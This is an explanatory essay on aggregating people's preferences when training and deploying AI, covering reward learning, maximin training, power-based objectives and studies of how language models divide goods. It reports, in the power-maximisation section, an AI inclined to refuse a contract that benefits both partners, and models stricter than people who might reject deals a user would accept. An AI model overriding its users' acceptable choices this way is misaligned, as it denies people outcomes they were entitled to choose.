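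The limit on drift can make the outcome much worse. In one hypothetical case, 97 percent of people value answer c at 1, answer a at 0.2 and answer b at 0, while the other 3 percent value b at 1 and the other two at 0. The original model almost never produces c, and training can't move it far in that direction, so the only practical options are a and b. If raters nearly always compare a and b with c, and hardly ever with each other, then with β at 5, b wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons with c and a wins 3.2 percent, so b gets the higher reward. The model learns to give b, which has an average value of 0.03, when it could have given a, which has an average value of 0.19.

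Here the method gives 3 percent of people what they want at the expense of everyone else, so it doesn't simply favour majorities. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from such cases can grow exponentially with β, and that direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward, has the same problem.

One recommended alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a way of answering that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other way the model could answer. Its name comes from Nash's work on games, and it doesn't use the Nash rule. It would still drop the allergy warning, because the shorter answer wins when raters compare the two.

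In all of these results, the goal is the best average. A method that always reached it would choose Steep for Ann and Bo, so even perfect training in this sense would not settle the argument about unequal gains. Harsanyi wanted envy filtered out, but the training does not do this. If many raters mark down plans that put a colleague far ahead, those plans get lower rewards, whether the raters were envious or had noticed something unfair.

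### Who loses, and by how much

An average doesn't show how a model treats each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing a trained model with one that picks between each pair of options at random. A person counts as harmed if the trained model serves them worse than random choice would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the usual training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing one rater at random for each question and answering as that rater would. They assume that the questions people ask later resemble the ones in training, and that each person's values are a weighted sum of features of the answers. In the painkiller example, the model would include the warning 45.5 percent of the time. It wouldn't always leave the warning out, because they also assume that a model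 chooses between answers with the probabilities its reward implies, instead of always giving the one with the highest reward.

One study applied its method to 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers. Both the usual training and a model that maximised total welfare harmed some of them.

The random-rater result also shows that raters can pull the model towards their favoured side by picking it more consistently than their real feelings would lead them to. If the 80 people without the allergy did this, they could cut the share of answers with the warning from 45.5 percent to about 20 percent. The 20 with the allergy couldn't offset this, because they already choose consistently and so have no way to exaggerate.

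Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting people who would lose by maximising total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor. This amounts to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. With the chatbot ratings, floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for this loss in average welfare, and everyone else would have done better without them, which is a milder version of the problem with Gregg's veto.

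A floor restricts an agent less when the agent makes many different decisions. Suppose Ann and Bo's agent only has to choose between Steep and Middle. Always choosing Steep gives Ann 3 points more than tossing a coin would and Bo 2 points less, so a floor at the coin-toss level forces the agent to toss the coin. Now suppose the agent also makes an equal number of decisions in which one option is 6 points better for Bo and 1 point worse for Ann. If it always chooses Steep in the first kind of decision and Bo's option in the second, then for each pair of decisions Ann gets 2.5 points more than she would from coin-tossing and Bo gets 1 point more, so both are above the floor.

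### Training for the worst-off

Some researchers would replace the average altogether. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies maximin to training. Developers estimate a separate reward for each group of raters, then train the model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

With the values in the table, maximin does little for people with the allergy, because it would include the warning in just 13 percent of answers. The shorter answer is worth only 0.15 to the majority, so they count as the worse-off group unless the model usually leaves the warning out. But the majority are safe whichever answer they get. If we add 1 to both of their values to reflect this, the people with the allergy become the worse-off group, and maximin includes the warning every time.

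Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change anybody's choices, so raters' comparisons can't tell developers which group is worse off.

Maximin training rewards any change that benefits every group. It gives no reward for a change that benefits only the better-off, so it may miss gains that would leave nobody worse off. It responds to how the lowest group is doing, however far ahead the others are, and envy affects it only if raters express envy in their choices.

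### A few policies for many rules

Developers could also avoid committing themselves to one rule. They could train a small set of policies, each a complete way of behaving, so that for any rule in a large family, at least one policy comes close to the best. A convenient family is the power means:

M_p = ((w_A^p + w_B^p)/2)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the lower score counts for more. Near 0, the formula depends on the product of the scores, whereas the Nash rule would multiply gains over the baseline. As p falls without limit, the formula approaches maximin.

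| Option | p = 1 | p near 0 | p = −1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 21 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 12 |
| Middle | 20 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 16 |
| Level | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Middle achieves at least 94 percent of the best result under every rule from the average to maximin. If Ann and Bo would accept a shortfall of up to 6 percent, their agent could offer only Middle, and they would not have to agree on p. If they insisted on the exact best result under every rule, the agent would have to offer all three options.

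Except at the maximin extreme, each of these means rises when one person gains and nobody loses. A small set of policies may not keep this property, because a policy within 6 percent of the best can still be slightly worse for both partners than one the developers left out. Like the priority view, the means don't account for how well off people are relative to one another. When a set contains several policies, someone still has to pick one, so the method narrows the options without resolving the group's disagreement.

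### Increasing people's power instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should increase people's power without trying to find out what they want. Power here means the ability to reach a wide range of goals that people might have.

For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person could achieve it. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get a number, X. Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has an X of 4. Someone with an even chance of reaching each of the four has an X of only 1, because squaring penalises uncertainty. To compare situations at a given moment, the AI then uses this formula:

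Value = −(1/X_A + 1/X_B)

This is the strongest of the priority formulas considered earlier, applied to power instead of well-being. If Ann can reach eight goals and Bo two, the value is −0.625. If both can reach four, it is −0.5, so the AI ranks the equal arrangement higher, even though Ann and Bo can reach fewer goals in total.

Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to keep people from losing their last remaining choice. If Ann and Bo each have two goals within reach, reducing Bo to one lowers the value by 0.5, and no increase in Ann's power can make up for it. But the protection weakens in larger groups. If three people have two goals each, reducing one of them to a single goal and raising the other two to eight each improves the value from −1.5 to −1.25.

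The value rises whenever somebody gains power and nobody loses any. The AI may still reject some gains in well-being. For example, it would be inclined to refuse a contract that made both partners richer if being tied to one client for ten years reduced their power. Heitzig and Potham also want the AI to maximise "softly", choosing better options with higher probability instead of always taking the best, because they worry about what a relentless maximiser might do. The AI would therefore probably choose a clear gain for everyone, but it might not.

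The formula has no term for envy, and the power of people unaffected by a choice makes no difference to it. But it can reflect competition for positional goods. If getting the flat with the garden is one of Bo's possible goals, he loses power when Ann becomes able to outbid him. All of this depends on the AI modelling the world well enough to estimate what each person could achieve, which Heitzig and Potham assume.

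### How language models divide things among others

An agent built on an ordinary language model will have its own habits when it divides things, whatever its developers intended. To study these habits, researchers often use goods that nobody can split. Suppose Ann and Bo are furnishing their office with a desk, a monitor and a chair. Ann values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Bo at 35, 40 and 25. (The numbers come from an example in Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*.)

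| Ann gets | Bo gets | Ann's value | Bo's value | What is good about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Monitor | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| Chair | Desk | 35 | 35 | Equal |
| Desk | Monitor and chair | 45 | 65 | Best for the worse-off |
| Desk and chair | Monitor | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. The term doesn't describe anyone's feelings, and it doesn't mean equality. The equal division isn't envy-free, because Ann would rather have Bo's desk. The envy-free division leaves the chair in the corridor. Giving it to Bo would take nothing from Ann, but she would then prefer his share to hers. With these values, no division that uses all three items is envy-free.

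Hosseini and Khanna gave ten fair-division problems to four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), asking each for the fairest division 100 times per problem. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study. People often tried to make everyone equally well off. In one problem with a single perfectly equal solution, 32.6 percent of people proposed it, while GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Like people, the models sometimes threw away an item that nobody valued much to keep the division envy-free, which they did in two problems.

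When Hosseini and Khanna instead gave the models a list of divisions and asked them to choose the fairest, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. So GPT-4o and Claude could recognise equality as fair but seldom produced equal divisions themselves, perhaps partly because such divisions are hard to find. The models' explanations contained logical errors, and the models tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most.

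This matters for Ann and Bo because their agent both looks for options and chooses among them. A model like GPT-4o might well choose Level from a list of Steep, Middle and Level, but it might never come up with Level if it had to design the options itself.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested three of the same models on a much larger set of randomly generated problems. They told the models to divide the goods "fairly" and compared the results with the Nash rule's divisions. Since envy-free divisions often don't exist, they used a weaker standard, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share with one item removed. The highest-total division in the office example meets this standard because Bo would rather have his monitor than either the desk or the chair alone.

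| | Total value (100 = highest possible) | Weaker envy-free standard (100 = fully met) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94 | 17 |
| Nash rule | 86 | 100 |

The models gained 6 to 8 points of total value over the Nash rule but gave up most of the fairness. This seems to conflict with Hosseini and Khanna's finding that models often produce envy-free divisions, but a habit of giving each item to whoever values it most could explain both results. If everyone has a different favourite, this procedure will often leave nobody wanting to swap. Cookson and colleagues deliberately gave some people higher valuations overall, so the same procedure gives those people most of the goods. It also rewards exaggeration, since Ann could get more by claiming to value everything highly.

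Telling the models whether they were dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams made little difference. Describing the weaker standard to them helped slightly. When Cookson and colleagues presented the problem as pure mathematics, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o and Gemini improved more, but Claude still favoured the total. If Ann and Bo agree on a rule, they should therefore give their agent the formula without using the word "fair".

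*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-5, on a longer task. Each model handed out jobs one after another to 12 workers of differing ability, and could give most of the jobs to the best workers or spread them around. The paper measured equality on a scale from 0 to 1 and efficiency as successful jobs relative to their cost, then multiplied the two for an overall score.

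| | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Favour the most efficient workers | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Pick whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning, but the models produced a lot of inequality without getting most of the output that could have justified it. No model reached an efficiency above 70, while a simple rule reached 122, and 15 of the 20 models had a lower overall score than random choice. They may have struggled to learn who was good at what because they saw only the three most recent turns. Threats and temptations in the prompt also made their choices more equal, so the utilitarian leaning isn't very firm.

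The recipients in this experiment were small language models, which did not benefit from being given work. An allocator that concentrates work among programs might behave differently if the work were somebody's income. The two studies of fair division are also limited by the age of their models. Newer models probably make fewer calculation errors, and the gap between producing and recognising an equal division may have narrowed. Cookson and colleagues expect the habits that all their models share to last longer, because those habits may come from the text that developers use to train every model.

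### When the model gets a share

An agent that works for Ann and Bo gets no share of its own to compare with theirs. Tests in which a model plays for itself are therefore weak evidence of how it would divide things between them. Such tests would be more relevant if Ann and Bo each sent their own agent to negotiate. Hosseini and Khanna found that giving a model a stake changed its answers, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it, while people's answers stayed about the same.

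In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's small Gemma-7B model play the ultimatum game 100 times in each version, with between 2 and 10 units to divide. As a responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. They estimated its dislike of being behind (alpha) at 0.454 and its dislike of being ahead (beta) at 0.542. They call this an inversion of the human pattern that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

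The contrast with people is weaker than it looks, because most of the studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis contradict that assumption. Gemma's alpha of 0.454 is also very close to their human average of 0.467. Its beta looks high beside the human average of 0.331, but Corazzini and colleagues estimated it from the model's offers, and a proposer may offer nearly half just to avoid a refusal. The alpha estimate is doubtful too, because a player with that alpha should refuse any offer below 24 percent, and a player who accepts 1 unit out of 10 can't have an alpha above 0.125.

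*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. Each model was asked to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and to judge its own share. Each answered the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had already answered. Most models called envy-free divisions fair more often than people did, and other divisions less often.

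The models seem stricter than people, but how much stricter depends on the question. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, people said yes 73 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30 percent. When they asked whether the participant would like to swap with another pirate, people kept their share 31 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26 percent. People seem willing to call a share acceptable even when they would trade it for a better one, while the model mostly isn't. If Bo's agent judged shares the same way as the model, it might turn down a deal that Bo would have been content with.

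When a swap left both pirates at least as well off, every model took it more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 50 percent for people. This doesn't necessarily reflect concern for the other pirate, since the swap didn't hurt the model. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial share of people did. The people came mainly from the United States and Canada, and the treasure was imaginary.

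A model that puts little into a shared fund in a repeated game may be selfish, or it may have failed to plan for later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate these explanations in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimate how much weight a model gives to its own money, its partner's money, the gap between them and the environment. At the same time, they estimate how often it looks only one round ahead, repeats its last move or chooses at random.

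Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 kinds of simple choice and on three games about shared resources. In the simple choices, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own money and their partner's. In the games, they gave almost all of the weight to their own. In both settings, they gave close to zero weight to the gap between the two amounts. However, because the study uses one number for gaps in either direction, a model that avoided being behind and favoured being ahead could also score near zero.

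If one of these models took Bo's place and cared only about the partners' scores, the weights from the simple choices would lead it to pick Steep, which has the highest total. The weights from the games would lead it to pick Level, which is best for Bo. A developer who had tested the model only on simple choices would therefore expect it to be even-handed, but it would act selfishly in the games.

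Instructions can change these weights. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about reducing the gap, the estimated weight in the games averaged 0.98 out of 1. It averaged −0.99 when the instruction was to care only about widening the gap. The models followed moderate instructions less closely, and those given a target of −0.5 averaged −0.27. Users can therefore override a model's default indifference to inequality, but they would have to check how far the weight had moved.
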